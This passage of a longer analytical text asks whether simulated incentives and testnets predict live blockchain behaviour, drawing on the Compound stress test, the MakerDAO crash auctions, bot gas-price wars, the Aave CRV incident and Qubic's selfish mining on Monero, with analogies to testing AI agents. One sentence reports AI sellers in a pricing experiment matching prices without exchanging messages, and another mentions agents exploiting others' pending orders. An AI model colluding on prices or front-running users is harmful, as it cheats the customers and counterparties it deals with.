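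An abstract simulator could not have found this fault. SimBlock and BlockSim have no deposit contract, so they can't reproduce an error in its address. Their nodes all apply the same simple rule to every block, so changing the delays or bandwidth would never make three-fifths of them accept a block that the rest refuse. A researcher could add a rule that makes some nodes accept invalid blocks, but only after thinking of the possibility, and the simulation still wouldn't reveal that three real programs contained the same mistake. Running the real software revealed it on the first day. Finding such unanticipated faults is also the main reason to test real AI agents with their real tools and settings.

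Holesky was only a partial guide to Mainnet, where the three clients had the right address and would not have made this mistake. The failure still showed that several independent teams can make the same mistake at once, and that the software that protects validators from penalties can also trap them on the wrong chain. Client teams improved their recovery tools as a result. The queue of validators waiting to leave Holesky would have taken about a year to clear, which made the network useless for testing departures, so the developers launched Hoodi in March to replace it. They released Pectra on Mainnet on 7 May 2025, ten weeks after the failure.

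## Simulated incentives when costs and prices change under stress

The faults on Holesky came to light even though its tokens were worthless. A testnet reveals much less about what people will do for money, so researchers who study that have to simulate the financial incentives. The second premise of the transfer argument is that these simulated incentives match those of live markets. Evidence from blockchain lending suggests that they can match fairly well on an ordinary day but badly in a crash, because a crash changes the cost of taking part as well as prices.

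### Lending, collateral and liquidation

Anyone can borrow on Ethereum from a lending protocol, a set of smart contracts that takes deposits and makes loans. The protocol has no record of who the borrower is and no way to recover a debt in court, so the borrower must first deposit collateral worth more than the loan. Someone who deposits $1,500 of ether, Ethereum's currency, might borrow $1,000 in a stablecoin, a token whose price is supposed to stay at one dollar.

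If the price of ether falls so far that the collateral no longer covers the loan by the required margin, the protocol opens the loan to liquidation. Outsiders called liquidators, usually programs, can then repay debt in return for collateral at a discount. On Compound and Aave, two of the largest lending protocols, the discount is fixed and the first liquidator to get a transaction into a block earns it. MakerDAO used auctions instead. Under both systems, depositors are safe only if a liquidator finds it worthwhile to act before the collateral is worth less than the debt.

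Suppose a liquidator repays a $1,000 debt and receives ether worth $1,130, a discount of 13 per cent of the debt. It sells the ether at once, and the sale pushes the price down a little, costing it $30, a loss traders call slippage. The liquidator also pays an Ethereum transaction fee, which depends on how many other people are trying to use the network.

| | Quiet day | Congested day |
|---|---|---|
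| Discount | $130 | $130 |
| Slippage | −$30 | −$30 |
| Transaction fee | −$5 | −$150 |
| Result | $95 | −$50 |

On the congested day, the liquidator does not liquidate the loan. The loan stays open while the price of ether keeps falling, and the depositors eventually take the loss. In a simulator that holds the fee at $5, the liquidator liquidates every time, so the system looks safe.

Small loans are the first to become unprofitable to liquidate, because the fee is the same whatever the size of the loan. In *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found 350 such loans on Compound on 30 April 2021. All were open to liquidation, but a liquidator paying a $100 fee would have lost money on each one. The collateral behind them totaled only about $126,000, so the problem that day affected many loans but little money.

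### Three ways to give a simulated participant a motive

The researcher has to decide what makes a simulated liquidator act, because it has no built-in profit motive. The simplest choice is a fixed rule, such as "liquidate every loan below the threshold". Such a rule is easy to program and check, but the liquidator will follow it even when doing so loses money.

A simulator can instead give the liquidator a payoff to maximise. The program subtracts slippage and fees from the discount, tries different amounts, and acts if the best result is above zero. This liquidator would drop out when the fee reached $150, but only if the simulator raised the fee that high.

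The researcher can also fit a rule to past behaviour. If records show that liquidators dealt with 95 per cent of unsafe collateral within a few minutes, the researcher can make simulated liquidators do the same. *From Risk to Rescue* (Spadea and Seneviratne, 2026) applies this approach to borrowers. Its program learns from past transactions how soon a borrower is likely to repay debt or add collateral. When a loan is in danger, the program chooses the action the borrower would probably have taken first. Fitted rules can capture habits that nobody would think to include in a payoff, such as a borrower always adding collateral and never repaying early.

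The economist Robert Lucas explained the main weakness of fitted rules in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Governments were using statistical models to compare policies, and the models' equations summarised how households and firms had behaved in the past. Lucas objected that people had behaved that way partly because of the policies then in force, so a new policy could change the behaviour the equations described. One of his examples was a tax credit for business investment. Firms that expect the credit to end soon will hurry to invest while it lasts, and a model fitted to years when they expected it to stay will mispredict their response.

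A crash can change behaviour just as the policy changes Lucas wrote about can, because it changes which actions are profitable. A rule fitted to liquidators who always paid fees of about $5 contains no information about what they would do at $150. The usual answer to Lucas is to model people's goals instead of their past behaviour, since goals can stay the same while behaviour adapts to new conditions. That only helps if the simulator lets the relevant costs change, because a profit-maximising liquidator that always faces a $5 fee will behave just like one with a fixed rule.

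### The Compound stress test

The Block's *DeFi startup Compound commissions stress test to simulate default risks* reported that Compound had ordered a test of its lending protocol. Gauntlet, a company that simulates financial systems on blockchains, ran the test. Its *Compound Market Risk Assessment* (2020) is dated 29 February, twelve days before ether's worst crash in years.

In *An Analysis of the Market Risk to Participants in the Compound Protocol*, Kao, Chitra and colleagues (2020) ran Compound's real smart contracts with simulated users. The simulated liquidators maximised profit, and the simulated borrowers followed a fitted rule, with loan sizes and safety margins based on Compound's records.

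For the price of ether, S, they used a standard random process:

dS = μS dt + σS dW.

Over each short interval dt, the price changes by an average drift μ plus a random shock dW, and the volatility σ sets the typical size of the shocks. Kao and colleagues tried daily volatilities of up to 50 per cent. Ether's daily volatility was then about 3 per cent and had peaked at about 20 per cent. The formula has no term for liquidators' sales, so a wave of liquidations doesn't push the price path itself down.

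Slippage did depend on conditions. For a sale of size q, the loss per unit sold was Iσq, where I is a constant that the researchers estimated from the orders on the exchange Coinbase. The total loss therefore grows with the square of the sale. Ignoring the exchange's own charges, a liquidator with discount b and transaction fee f earns

bq − cq² − f, where c = Iσ.

The most profitable amount to liquidate is b/(2c), which earns b²/(4c) − f. In the stylised example, b is 0.13 and c is 0.00003, so that amount is about $2,170 and the profit before the fee is $141. If volatility doubles, c doubles and the profit before the fee falls to about $70. A liquidator who pays a $5 fee would still act, but one who pays $150 wouldn't have acted even before volatility rose.

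Kao and colleagues held the transaction fee constant in every run, so it didn't rise in a crash as the liquidators' other cost did. They also assumed that all liquidators sell their collateral immediately. They called this the worst case for Compound because the sales push prices down when other loans are already in danger, but Compound would be worse off if the liquidators didn't take part.

Each run simulated one day, and the researchers did 30 runs for each combination of volatility and total debt. A run failed if more than 1 per cent of the debt ended the day with too little collateral to cover it. Compound was safe at volatilities below 35 per cent, as long as its loans came to less than ether's daily trading volume, which the researchers cautiously put at $100 million. They concluded that even at the historical peak volatility of 20 per cent, Compound could grow to more than ten times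 its size with less than a 1 per cent chance of default.

Thirty runs are too few to support that last figure on their own. If the true chance of failure were 5 per cent, all 30 runs would still succeed about one time in five. The clean results at neighbouring settings add some support, but they all come from the same model.

The simulated price range was wide enough to cover a crash like the one on 12 March, when ether fell 43 per cent within hours. In the model, with no drift, a one-day fall of that size happens about once in 300 days at 20 per cent volatility and once in 13 days at 35 per cent. The runs near the top of the safe range therefore probably included some falls that large, but no run included a rise in fees.

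This may not have changed the result for Compound. In the simulation, fees were a tiny part of liquidators' costs, while slippage took more than 30 per cent of their revenue on the most volatile days. Fees that small can rise several times without stopping many large liquidations. The crash doesn't refute the forecast, but it shows that the researchers had left out a condition that mattered elsewhere.

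### What Compound's users did

Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquidations*, measured liquidations on Compound between May 2019 and September 2020. Their figures partly support the stress test's picture of liquidators. The share of liquidable positions that liquidators took in the same block in which the loan became unsafe rose from 26 per cent in 2019 to about 70 per cent in 2020. Real liquidators were at first much slower than the simulated ones, then caught up, probably because there was so much money to be made. These percentages only count loans that were liquidated, so they don't show how many unsafe loans nobody liquidated.

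On 15 June 2020, Compound introduced COMP, a tradable token that lets holders vote on the protocol's rules. Compound gave new tokens to everyone who lent or borrowed, and from July it allocated them according to how much people borrowed. Borrowing had always cost money, but borrowers could now make a profit if their tokens were worth more than the interest they paid.

Users responded by depositing money, borrowing against it, depositing what they had borrowed, and repeating the process. Perez and colleagues found 2,141 accounts doing this, which together held over $600 million, about half of all deposits. The largest depositor had put in $342 million, of which about $55 million was its own money, and had borrowed $247 million. That is about ten times what all Compound users together owed in stablecoins when Gauntlet ran its test. From early July, a price move of 5 per cent or less could have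 made between $350 million and $600 million of collateral subject to liquidation.

This is close to a textbook case of Lucas's objection. The simulated borrowers in the stress test were as cautious as people who had to pay to borrow, but Compound then began paying people to borrow. Tenfold growth may well have been safe with cautious borrowers, but as Compound grew, its borrowers kept thinner margins. Simulating more price crashes would not have exposed the problem, because borrowers were responding to a change in the rules.

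Transaction fees pose a separate difficulty, because they result partly from the competition that the simulator is supposed to reproduce. Qin and colleagues examined 28,138 liquidations on Aave, Compound, MakerDAO and dYdX, from the start of each protocol to April 2021. Where the discount was fixed, liquidators paid an above-average transaction fee in 74 per cent of liquidations, which suggests that they were outbidding one another for a place in the next block. Each liquidator's costs therefore depend on what the others do, so a researcher can't look up the correct fee and enter it.

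### MakerDAO's auctions in March 2020

MakerDAO issues a stablecoin called Dai. Users lock ether in a "vault" and create Dai as a loan, and the ether must be worth at least one and a half times the debt. In March 2020, whenever a vault fell below that level, MakerDAO's contracts auctioned its ether in lots of up to 50 ether. Bidders, known as keepers, first competed over how much of the debt they would repay for the whole lot. Once a keeper offered to repay all of it, they competed by offering to accept less ether, and the borrower got back the rest. The auction closed if ten minutes passed without a better bid.

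The auction works if several keepers want the ether, because each has a reason to outbid the others until the price is close to the market price. *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* (Kjaeer, 2021) found that the system worked well most of the time. But the contracts set no minimum price, so a keeper without rivals could win with a bid of almost nothing.

On 12 March, as fear of the coronavirus spread through financial markets, ether lost 43 per cent of its value within hours. Traders rushed to sell their ether while borrowers tried to save their vaults. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and users bid a price per unit in gwei, or billionths of an ether. According to ConsenSys' *How the Ethereum Blockchain Network Performed During the Global Market Shocks*, the average gas price was 78 gwei on 12 March and 85 the next day, compared with about 12 in the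 days that followed. MakerDAO's price updates got stuck in the queue, which gave borrowers a little more time, but the updates set off a wave of auctions when they went through.

MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts about four active keepers. One, run by the Maker Foundation, had technical problems and couldn't bid for several hours. Another ran out of Dai, which had become so scarce that it traded at almost $1.13. The remaining two repeatedly won auctions with bids close to zero. A participant explained in *Episode 77* (2020), the summary of that day's governance call, that the lowest bids were a billionth of a billionth of a Dai.

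Even a keeper with money and working software could fail to get a bid through. Blocknative's *Evidence of Mempool Manipulation on Black Thursday* traces one auction, number 1866, through the lists of pending transactions. A bot bid nearly zero at 15:59:50. At 16:08:01, with almost two minutes left, another keeper sent a much higher bid and offered more than twice the gas price. But Ethereum numbers each account's transactions and processes them in order. Overloaded nodes had dropped one of this keeper's earlier transactions, so every later one had to wait, whatever fee it offered. At 16:15:31, after the auction had ended, the keeper tried again at ten times the gas price, but that bid was stuck behind the same gap.

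The stylised example, in which the liquidator stays away because the fee is greater than the profit, captures only part of this. In MakerDAO's auctions, a lot of 50 ether was worth more than $4,000 even at the day's lowest price, and keepers were winning such lots for practically nothing, so a fee of $150 would hardly have mattered. About half of the active keepers couldn't bid for hours, however much they stood to gain. To reproduce the failure, a simulator would have needed to model a variable fee, dropped transactions, keepers with a limited supply of Dai, and bots that break under load.

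Blocknative counted 3,994 auctions, 1,462 of which were won by bids near zero, and valued the collateral lost in those at $8.32 million. MakerDAO itself counted 4,447 auctions involving about 1,200 vaults. The auctions left MakerDAO about 5.4 million Dai short. Its reserve for such losses was 500,000 Dai, which a speaker on the governance call described as "an arbitrary number". To cover the shortfall, MakerDAO created 20,980 new units of MKR, its voting token, and sold them for 5.3 million Dai, which diluted the existing holders.

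Borrowers had expected to pay a 13 per cent penalty if their vaults failed, but many lost all their collateral. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) quotes an estimate that they received up to $2.5 million less than they would have if the auctions had worked. This is probably compatible with Blocknative's larger figure of $8.32 million, since most of that money would have gone to repay the borrowers' debts anyway.

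Blocknative, which sells tools for monitoring pending transactions, argues that someone caused the congestion deliberately. It recorded bots that kept replacing their own low-fee transactions, in one case 418 times in under an hour. But it concedes that an ordinary trading strategy might explain the pattern, and MakerDAO found too little evidence to decide whether an attack had occurred.

MakerDAO's token holders voted on changes the next day. *Governance Polls*, the notice of the vote, proposed more time between bids so that keepers could overcome network problems, and larger lots to reduce the number of transactions. Auctions now lasted six hours, as MakerDAO's *The Maker Protocol’s Liquidations System Upgrade 1.2 Is Live* (2020) later explained. MakerDAO also began to accept USDC, a stablecoin whose value doesn't fall with ether's, as collateral.

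Longer auctions are riskier for keepers, because the price of ether can keep moving while they wait. Qin and colleagues found 641 MakerDAO auctions in which the winner lost money for this reason. MakerDAO later switched to auctions in which the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it.

### What MakerDAO had modelled beforehand

The public record doesn't show that a simulation had wrongly predicted safety before these events. MakerDAO didn't mention any earlier simulation of the auctions in its account of the crisis. On the governance call, the speaker who led the discussion of risk said the following week's presentation was to have been about the size of the reserve. This suggests that the work was unfinished, though it doesn't rule out an earlier test.

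The company Chaos Labs started building a test platform for MakerDAO in November 2021. It writes in *Pushing Economic Security Boundaries with MakerDAO* that earlier attempts had failed because the tools were slow and hard to use, with single simulations taking 20 minutes or more. It gives no dates for those attempts, so they may have come before or after the crash.

Outside researchers had come closer to identifying the danger. In *The Decentralized Financial Crisis*, published in February 2020, Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues (2020) ran a simplified lending protocol through many random scenarios and showed that it could become insolvent if buyers for the collateral disappeared. Kao and colleagues noted that MakerDAO's auctions could add to the risk by causing delays. Neither team had tested MakerDAO's actual auctions on a congested network. The events of March 2020 are therefore good evidence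 of what a simulator of such a market needs to include, but not of how well any particular simulator predicts.

### Simulators in which fees respond

A simulator can let fees change with demand instead of holding them constant. It can give each block limited room, let participants bid for it and drop the lowest bids, so that the participants' own bids create the congestion. The same approach would suit AI agents that share a service of limited capacity, like the ones that sent 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs. The designer would let delays and refusals grow with the agents' traffic instead of setting them in advance.

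Chaos Labs' *Maker Simulation Series* describes a simulation on a copy of the live Ethereum network in which ether fell from $1,200 to $750 in under 90 minutes. The fall set off 30 auctions covering more than 17 million Dai of debt, and two keepers competed for them. One always spent 1 per cent of its expected profit on the transaction fee. The other started at 1 per cent, doubled its offer after every lost auction, and went back to 1 per cent after a win, so fees in this simulation rise with competition.

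The second keeper still follows a rule that its designers made up. After seven losses in a row, it would offer 128 per cent of its expected profit, which a real keeper would do only by mistake or to profit outside MakerDAO. The two keepers also compete mainly with each other, whereas real keepers in March 2020 were competing with everyone else trying to use Ethereum. Chaos Labs reports no comparison with real auctions.

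Another simulation in Goldberg's *Maker Simulation Series* is meant to replay the March 2020 crash. Goldberg describes the price as falling by 1.2 per cent every 100 blocks for 2,500 blocks. The total fall is about 26 per cent if each drop is a share of the current price, or 30 per cent if it is a share of the original price. Both are smaller than the real fall of 43 per cent.

Some later models still leave out transaction fees. Chaudhary and Pinna (2022), in *A multi-asset, agent-based approach applied to DeFi lending protocol modelling*, found a default risk below 0.1 per cent for 0VIX, a lending protocol that one of them worked for, even when volatility rose more than tenfold. Their simulated liquidators maximise profit after slippage but pay no separate transaction fee. This omission is more reasonable for 0VIX than for MakerDAO, because 0VIX was to run on Polygon, a network with much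 lower fees. The model also fixes the amount of money available to buy collateral, so buyers never disappear, and its borrowers do nothing to save their loans.

Their paper does contain a useful result about delay. If the discount is b, a partial liquidation makes a loan safer only while

debt ÷ collateral < 1 ÷ (1 + b).

With a 13 per cent discount, the limit is a debt-to-collateral ratio of about 88 per cent. Suppose liquidators are late, and a debt of $1,000 has only $1,100 of collateral left. A liquidator who repays $500 takes $565 of ether, leaving $500 of debt and $535 of collateral. The ratio has risen from 91 to 93 per cent, so the liquidation has made the loan riskier. A protocol can't simply offer a bigger discount to attract liquidators in a crisis, because this lowers the limit and leaves them less time to act.

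Simulated prices also need to respond to liquidations. Lehar and Parlour (2022), in *Systemic Fragility in Decentralized Markets*, studied liquidations on Compound and Aave and found that collateral sales had both temporary and permanent effects on prices at nine exchanges. The permanent effect can push other loans below their liquidation thresholds. A simulator that charges liquidators for slippage but leaves the price path unchanged will miss this.

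Simulations are rarely checked against real events. One exception is Gauntlet's *Aave Protocol Liquidation Retrospective* (2021), which compares the company's own simulation of Aave with the crash of May 2021. The three assets with the largest share of liquidations were among those the simulation had identified as risky. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test if the simulation had identified many assets, and it does not show that the simulation can predict how liquidators behave when fees rise. Gauntlet also found that the highest 1 per cent of gas bids were at about 1,000 to 4,000 gwei in May 2021, compared with at least 400 in March 2020. A stress test with fees based on the March 2020 crash would therefore have set them too low for May 2021.

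A stricter test is possible because the prices, the auctions and a sample of the pending transactions from March 2020 are public. Researchers could give a simulator the fall in ether's price and the state of MakerDAO's vaults just before it, while withholding the fees and bids. If gas prices in the simulator then rose about sevenfold and bids near zero won roughly a third of the auctions, researchers would have good reason to trust its simulated incentives under stress.

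## Strategies and motives that simulations of blockchain markets leave out

A simulator could reproduce every fee and bid of March 2020 and still mislead its users, because simulated participants can do only what a programmer has allowed. Real participants invent strategies, and some have motives outside the system. So for premise 2 to hold, that simulated incentives match those of live markets, a simulation needs accurate prices and costs, and participants with roughly the same options and motives as real ones. Blockchain simulations have often fallen short on both options and motives, although one forecast the main effects of Ethereum's 2021 fee reform.

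### Closed strategy sets

A strategy is a plan for what to do in each situation. A simulator has a closed strategy set when its authors fix the list of possible strategies in advance. Call the list S, and let u(s) be the profit from strategy s. If the simulated participants maximise profit, the simulator can find the best strategy on the list, s*, for which

u(s*) ≥ u(s) for every s in S.

The inequality doesn't cover any strategy outside S. The liquidators in Compound's stress test could choose how much debt to repay, or do nothing. They couldn't copy a rival's transaction or outbid the rival for an earlier place in the block. Thousands of extra runs would not have revealed any profit in doing so, because liquidators have the same list of actions in every run.

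### Bots that bid for a place in the block

Bots on Ethereum were already competing in this way by 2017. They looked for mistakes on decentralised exchanges, which are smart contracts that let people trade tokens without a broker. If someone misplaced a decimal point and offered to buy a token at ten times the market price, a bot could buy the token from another trader and sell it to them. Both trades happened in a single transaction that either completed or cancelled as a whole, so the bot couldn't get stuck with the token. However, only the first bot to trade made the profit.

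*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) records a contest of this kind between two bots on 15 November 2018. The prize was about 0.79 ether, then worth $267. The table shows some of the bots' bids, in gwei per unit of gas.

| Seconds since first bid | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 25.10 | |
| 1.6 | | 25.00, then 28.75 |
| 1.7 | 28.81 | |
| 4.9 | 134.02 | |
| 5.6 | | 133.76 |
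| 13.4 | 7,716.48 | 7,701.08 (at 13.5) |
| 13.8 | | 8,856.24 |

Bot A sent its transaction to the network, where anyone could read it before a miner put it in a block. Bot B bid slightly less for the same opportunity, then raised its bid. To outbid B, A resent its transaction with a higher gas price but the same serial number, so miners treated it as a replacement. Each bot replaced its transaction this way more than 40 times. Miners generally put the highest bid first, and the miner of the next block put A's bid of 134.02 gwei ahead of B's 133.76. The bots kept bidding for several more seconds, presumably because they had not yet received the block.

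The winning transaction cost A about $5, leaving a profit of about $260. B's transaction also went into the block, but it failed because the trade was no longer available. B still paid about $1.50 for the attempted computation. Daian and colleagues call this contest a priority gas auction, which differs from an ordinary auction because the loser also pays.

That rule helps explain the enormous late bids. At 7,716 gwei, A would have paid 0.87 ether to win 0.79, a loss of about 0.08. But if A had stayed at its previous bid of 5,835 gwei and lost, a failed attempt like B's would have cost it about 0.20 ether. A would therefore have lost less by overpaying than by giving up, and B was in much the same position.

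A simulator of honest fee-payers can't produce this auction. In such a model, each user bids according to what they decide their transaction is worth, and fees rise when more users arrive. Here the price rose fivefold in five seconds because of two bots and one typing error. To reproduce that, a simulator would need participants who can read pending transactions and replace their own, and a market in which the order of transactions within a block determines who gets the money. Simulators of Bitcoin payments can reasonably leave out the effects of transaction order, because it usually makes no difference which of two unrelated payments comes first in a block.

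The omission also affects conclusions about miners. Daian and colleagues point out that a miner who controls the order of transactions can take such profits directly or collect them through fees. If an old block contains enough of these profits, a miner might gain by rewriting the chain to claim them. A simulator that pays miners only the standard reward and ordinary fees would make this attack look unprofitable.

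The researchers found at least $6 million in revenue from simple, risk-free trades of this kind. They probably missed a lot, because they covered only some exchanges. Most opportunities attracted only one bot, and the median profit was 65 per cent of the revenue. Even in contested auctions, the winners kept most of the revenue on average. Daian and colleagues suspected that bots were holding down their bids at the miners' expense without an explicit agreement, much as the AI sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment matched prices without exchanging messages.

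The researchers' own work also changed the market. In August 2017, they published an early report on these opportunities and tried out a bot, which won 58 per cent of the trades it attempted. Other bots soon outcompeted it, and most of the leading bots they later studied had appeared shortly after the report. A simulator based on traders' behaviour in July 2017 would have been out of date within months, partly because researchers had explained what those traders were missing.

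Testing real AI agents removes part of this problem, since nobody has to list their strategies in advance. But the artificial market still limits what they can try. Algithami (2026) warns in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that agents must treat the public queue of pending transactions as hostile. If a test market handles every request privately and in order of arrival, testers can't see whether an agent would exploit other people's pending orders or protect its own.

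### Gains made outside the system

A participant may also choose an action that loses money in the simulated system because it pays somewhere else. If L is the loss inside and G is the gain outside, the action is profitable whenever

G > L.

Suppose a trader can spend $10 to disrupt a lending protocol, and the disruption will reduce the price of the protocol's own token by 10 per cent. A trader who has bet $150 on that fall gains $15, for a profit of $5 after the cost of the disruption. A simulated trader who considers only the protocol expects to lose $10, so never acts. The simulator also can't calculate the gain from the protocol's rules, because it depends on how much the trader has bet elsewhere.

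An incident on Aave in November 2022 shows how hard such motives are to identify. Over several days, a trader deposited the stablecoin USDC and borrowed CRV, the token of the exchange Curve. The loan peaked at about 92 million CRV, worth some $60 million. Borrowing CRV was a way to short it, by selling the borrowed tokens in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The bet failed, and Aave's contracts opened the loan to liquidation.

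A liquidator had to obtain CRV to repay the debt, and large purchases tend to push up the price of a thinly traded token. Blockworks reported in *Feature or Flaw?* that liquidators closed the position in 385 small transactions over 50 minutes. The collateral ran out before the debt was repaid, which left Aave with a shortfall of 2.64 million CRV. The trader had lost about $10 million.

In *[ARC] Repay excess debt in CRV market for Aave V2 ETH*, llamaxyz and Gauntlet (2022), two groups that advised Aave, proposed how to cover the loss. They put the bad debt at about $1.6 million, and later at almost $1.9 million because the price of CRV had risen. They noted that Gauntlet had already identified CRV as a potential risk in a post on Aave's forum. Part of the weakness was that Aave's second version limited borrowing by the type of collateral, not by the token borrowed. USDC was good collateral,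 so users could borrow a large amount against it, even of a token that would be hard to buy back. A later version could cap how much of each token users borrowed.

llamaxyz and Gauntlet also wrote that the loss was "well within the bounds of projected VaR". VaR, or value at risk, is a loss that a model expects the system to exceed only rarely. The statement is weak evidence for Gauntlet's simulations, because a small loss falls below any large ceiling, whatever caused it. The proposal doesn't give the projected figure or explain whether any simulated trader had behaved like this one. Gauntlet did have money at stake in its advice, though. It contributed a refund fund worth about $280,000, roughly a sixth of the original estimate of the loss.

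Accounts of the motive differ. The Defiant's *Aave Decommissions Low Liquidity Asset Pools To Protect Against Attacks* treats the trade as an attack and names Avraham Eisenberg as the trader. He had taken $116 million from another protocol, Mango Markets, the month before. Eisenberg told Blockworks, "I do not view this as an attack on either side", and would not discuss any role in it beyond noting that a founder of Curve had a nine-figure bet on CRV through Aave. On one reading, the trade targeted the founder, and Aave's loss was a side effect. If the price had fallen far enough, liquidators would have sold the founder's CRV, pushing the price down further and making the short profitable.

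Alternatively, the trader may have expected to lose money on Aave and profit elsewhere. A bet against Aave's own token probably can't explain the trade by itself. The token fell 11 per cent, from about $56 to $50, so recovering $10 million would have taken a bet of about $90 million, more than the CRV loan. The trader could have profited from the rise in CRV's price by buying a large amount on another exchange, but that purchase wouldn't appear in Aave's records. None of these accounts identifies such a purchase, and the trader may have just made a bad bet. The incident therefore doesn't establish that G was greater than L.

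Modellers can calculate the lowest L, the least an attacker would have to spend to cause a given amount of damage, without knowing anyone's outside position. If $10 million of losses can put $100 million of other people's deposits at risk, the designers should assume that somebody might have a reason to spend that much. Aave took a similar precaution on 27 November by freezing 17 thinly traded markets, which made sense whatever the trader had wanted.

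### Selfish mining in theory and on Monero

Selfish mining raises the opposite problem, since it is profitable in simulations but researchers have rarely detected it on live networks. If a selfish miner is two hidden blocks ahead when the other miners find a block, it publishes both, and theirs becomes stale. If it is only one block ahead, it must publish immediately and hope its block wins the race against theirs.

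Let α be the selfish miner's share of computing power, and γ the chance that an honest miner who finds the next block during such a race builds on the selfish miner's block. In the standard model, by Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer, the selfish miner's long-run share of blocks is

R = [α(1 − α)²(4α + γ(1 − 2α)) − α³] ÷ [1 − α(1 + (2 − α)α)].

An honest miner's expected share of blocks equals its share of the mining power, α. A selfish miner's share also depends on γ, the fraction of honest mining power that builds on the selfish miner's block when two branches tie. If γ is zero, selfish mining breaks even at one third of the total power. A selfish miner with 40 per cent of the power gets 48 per cent of the blocks, but one with 28 per cent gets only about 24 per cent.

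Selfish mining may be rare because few miners are that large and because the profit comes late. A selfish miner can't add more blocks to the chain than it finds, and it loses some of those in races. So at first it gets a larger share of a smaller total and earns no more coins than before. It earns more only after the network responds to the shortage of blocks by making mining easier. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, or about every two weeks. Scatena and colleagues simulated only two days and measured the selfish miner's share of all rewards, so their result doesn't show that a miner would have earned more coins in that time.

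Miners also have reasons to avoid a scandal, since their equipment and coins lose value if people stop trusting the currency. Some selfish mining may have gone unnoticed, because a short campaign can look like a run of ordinary forks.

In the best-documented case, a blockchain project called Qubic directed its miners to Monero, a privacy-focused currency, in August 2025 and announced a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, reconstructed the campaign from Monero node records, Qubic's instructions to its miners, data from Monero users watching Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic later disclosed. Qubic produced about 23 per cent of all blocks on average and reached half only for a few short intervals. Lee and Kim identified ten periods of probable selfish mining, when Qubic's estimated share of computing power averaged 28.33 per cent.

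| | Share of blocks in the main chain |
|---|---|
| Honest mining with the same power | 28.33% |
| Qubic, observed | 25.75% |
| Standard selfish mining, predicted | 24.56% |
| A more cautious version, predicted | 23.71% |

As the theory predicted, a miner of this size lost by mining selfishly. Qubic did better than honest mining would have in two of the periods. In both it had slightly more than a third of the mining power, though it also won more races than the model assumed. Over the whole campaign, including the gaps between periods, Qubic added 11,045 blocks to the chain, 4 per cent fewer than honest mining would have produced. The shortfall would have been about twice as large if Monero's mining difficulty had not fallen after the selfish periods.

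Lee and Kim also found behaviour that no standard model includes. At eleven points in the chain, Qubic mined two competing blocks, probably because it had failed to coordinate its miners. Monero users reconstructed some of Qubic's secret blocks and tried to publish them first. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later by withholding transactions from the unfinished blocks it shared with its miners. Lee and Kim couldn't determine how much the users' efforts reduced Qubic's income.

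Qubic may have had motives beyond mining income. It reported selling the Monero it earned to pay bonuses to its miners and to buy back and destroy its own QUBIC tokens, and the campaign brought it publicity. Lee and Kim compare this to a "Goldfinger attack", in which the attacker benefits from damage to a currency. Price changes over the period are not evidence that the campaign worked, since Monero fell by 1 per cent and QUBIC by 43 per cent. A simulation of mining rewards would have correctly calculated that Qubic would lose by mining selfishly, but it would have been wrong to infer that Qubic would mine honestly.

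### Prizes in place of real stakes

Some developers have tried to observe such behaviour directly by letting real people attack a testnet. Since test tokens are nearly worthless, the organisers have to supply a reason to steal or defend them. In *Experimental Economics: Induced Value Theory* (1976), the economist Vernon Smith described how an experimenter can give people a motive to acquire something useless by paying them for it.

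Suppose the experimenter will pay a participant $5 for a first token, $3 for a second and $1 for a third. If tokens sell for $2, a participant who wants money will buy two. More generally, if V(q) is the payment for q tokens and p is the price of each, the participant earns

V(q) − pq

and keeps buying until the payment for one more token, V′(q), has fallen to p. The experimenter needn't know anything about the participant's tastes, except that they prefer more money to less. Smith later added further conditions. The payment must depend on what participants do, and it must outweigh their other motives, such as avoiding effort or embarrassment.

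Cosmos, a network of connected blockchains, tried something similar with Game of Stakes, a testnet contest held before its main blockchain, the Cosmos Hub, went live in 2019. The goal, according to Cosmos' *Announcing — Incentivized Testnet Game*, was to simulate the live network and stress-test its features. Cosmos' *The Game of Stakes is Open for Registration!!* offered the winners 300,000 Atoms, the future network's currency, including 10,000 for the player who accumulated the most test stake. It encouraged players to modify their software, collude to exclude others and send deceptive traffic to rivals' nodes. But players had to prove their identity and sign a waiver, and the rules banned some kinds of attack.

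In *Game of Stakes Closing Ceremonies*, Manian (2019) called the contest "an enormous success". The most ambitious attack came from a player called BitFish, which entered under many identities and formed a large cartel. The organisers noticed an unexpected number of passports from Southeast Asia and a batch of registrations from one hosting company. BitFish never made the more damaging attacks possible with over a third of the stake. Manian thought it held back because such an attack would have made the other players respond sooner. There was also little censorship, apparently because few validators were willing to run modified software.

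The prizes only partly met Smith's conditions. They were worth having, but they depended only loosely on players' actions. According to the announcement, players would be ranked by stake, but in recommending 50 winners Manian also rewarded reliability and contributions to the game, including BitFish's attack. Players therefore had some reason to impress the organisers as well as to win. Many validators also hoped to attract customers on the live network, and a reputation for censoring rivals might have cost them more than a prize was worth. They would have the same motive on the live network, so the lack of censorship in the game may have been realistic.

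The live network soon had a problem involving a different incentive. Validators and their backers on the Cosmos Hub had to wait 21 days to withdraw a deposit, so that the network could penalise them for misconduct in the meantime. In May 2019, someone reported that backers could withdraw a deposit immediately if they first transferred it to an inactive validator. Cosmos (2019) found records of several uses of the flaw, probably by others as well as the person who reported it. Validators installed a fix on 31 May.

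The advisory doesn't mention whether the contest's software had the same flaw, so there may have been nothing for Game of Stakes players to find. Even if it was there, the prizes gave them little reason to look for it. They won by accumulating stake, and they couldn't sell test tokens for money. Fast withdrawal is valuable to someone who wants to sell before the price falls, or to misbehave and leave before the penalty. Smith's method creates only the motives that the experimenter rewards, so a contest that rewards accumulation is a poor test of how people behave when they want to withdraw.

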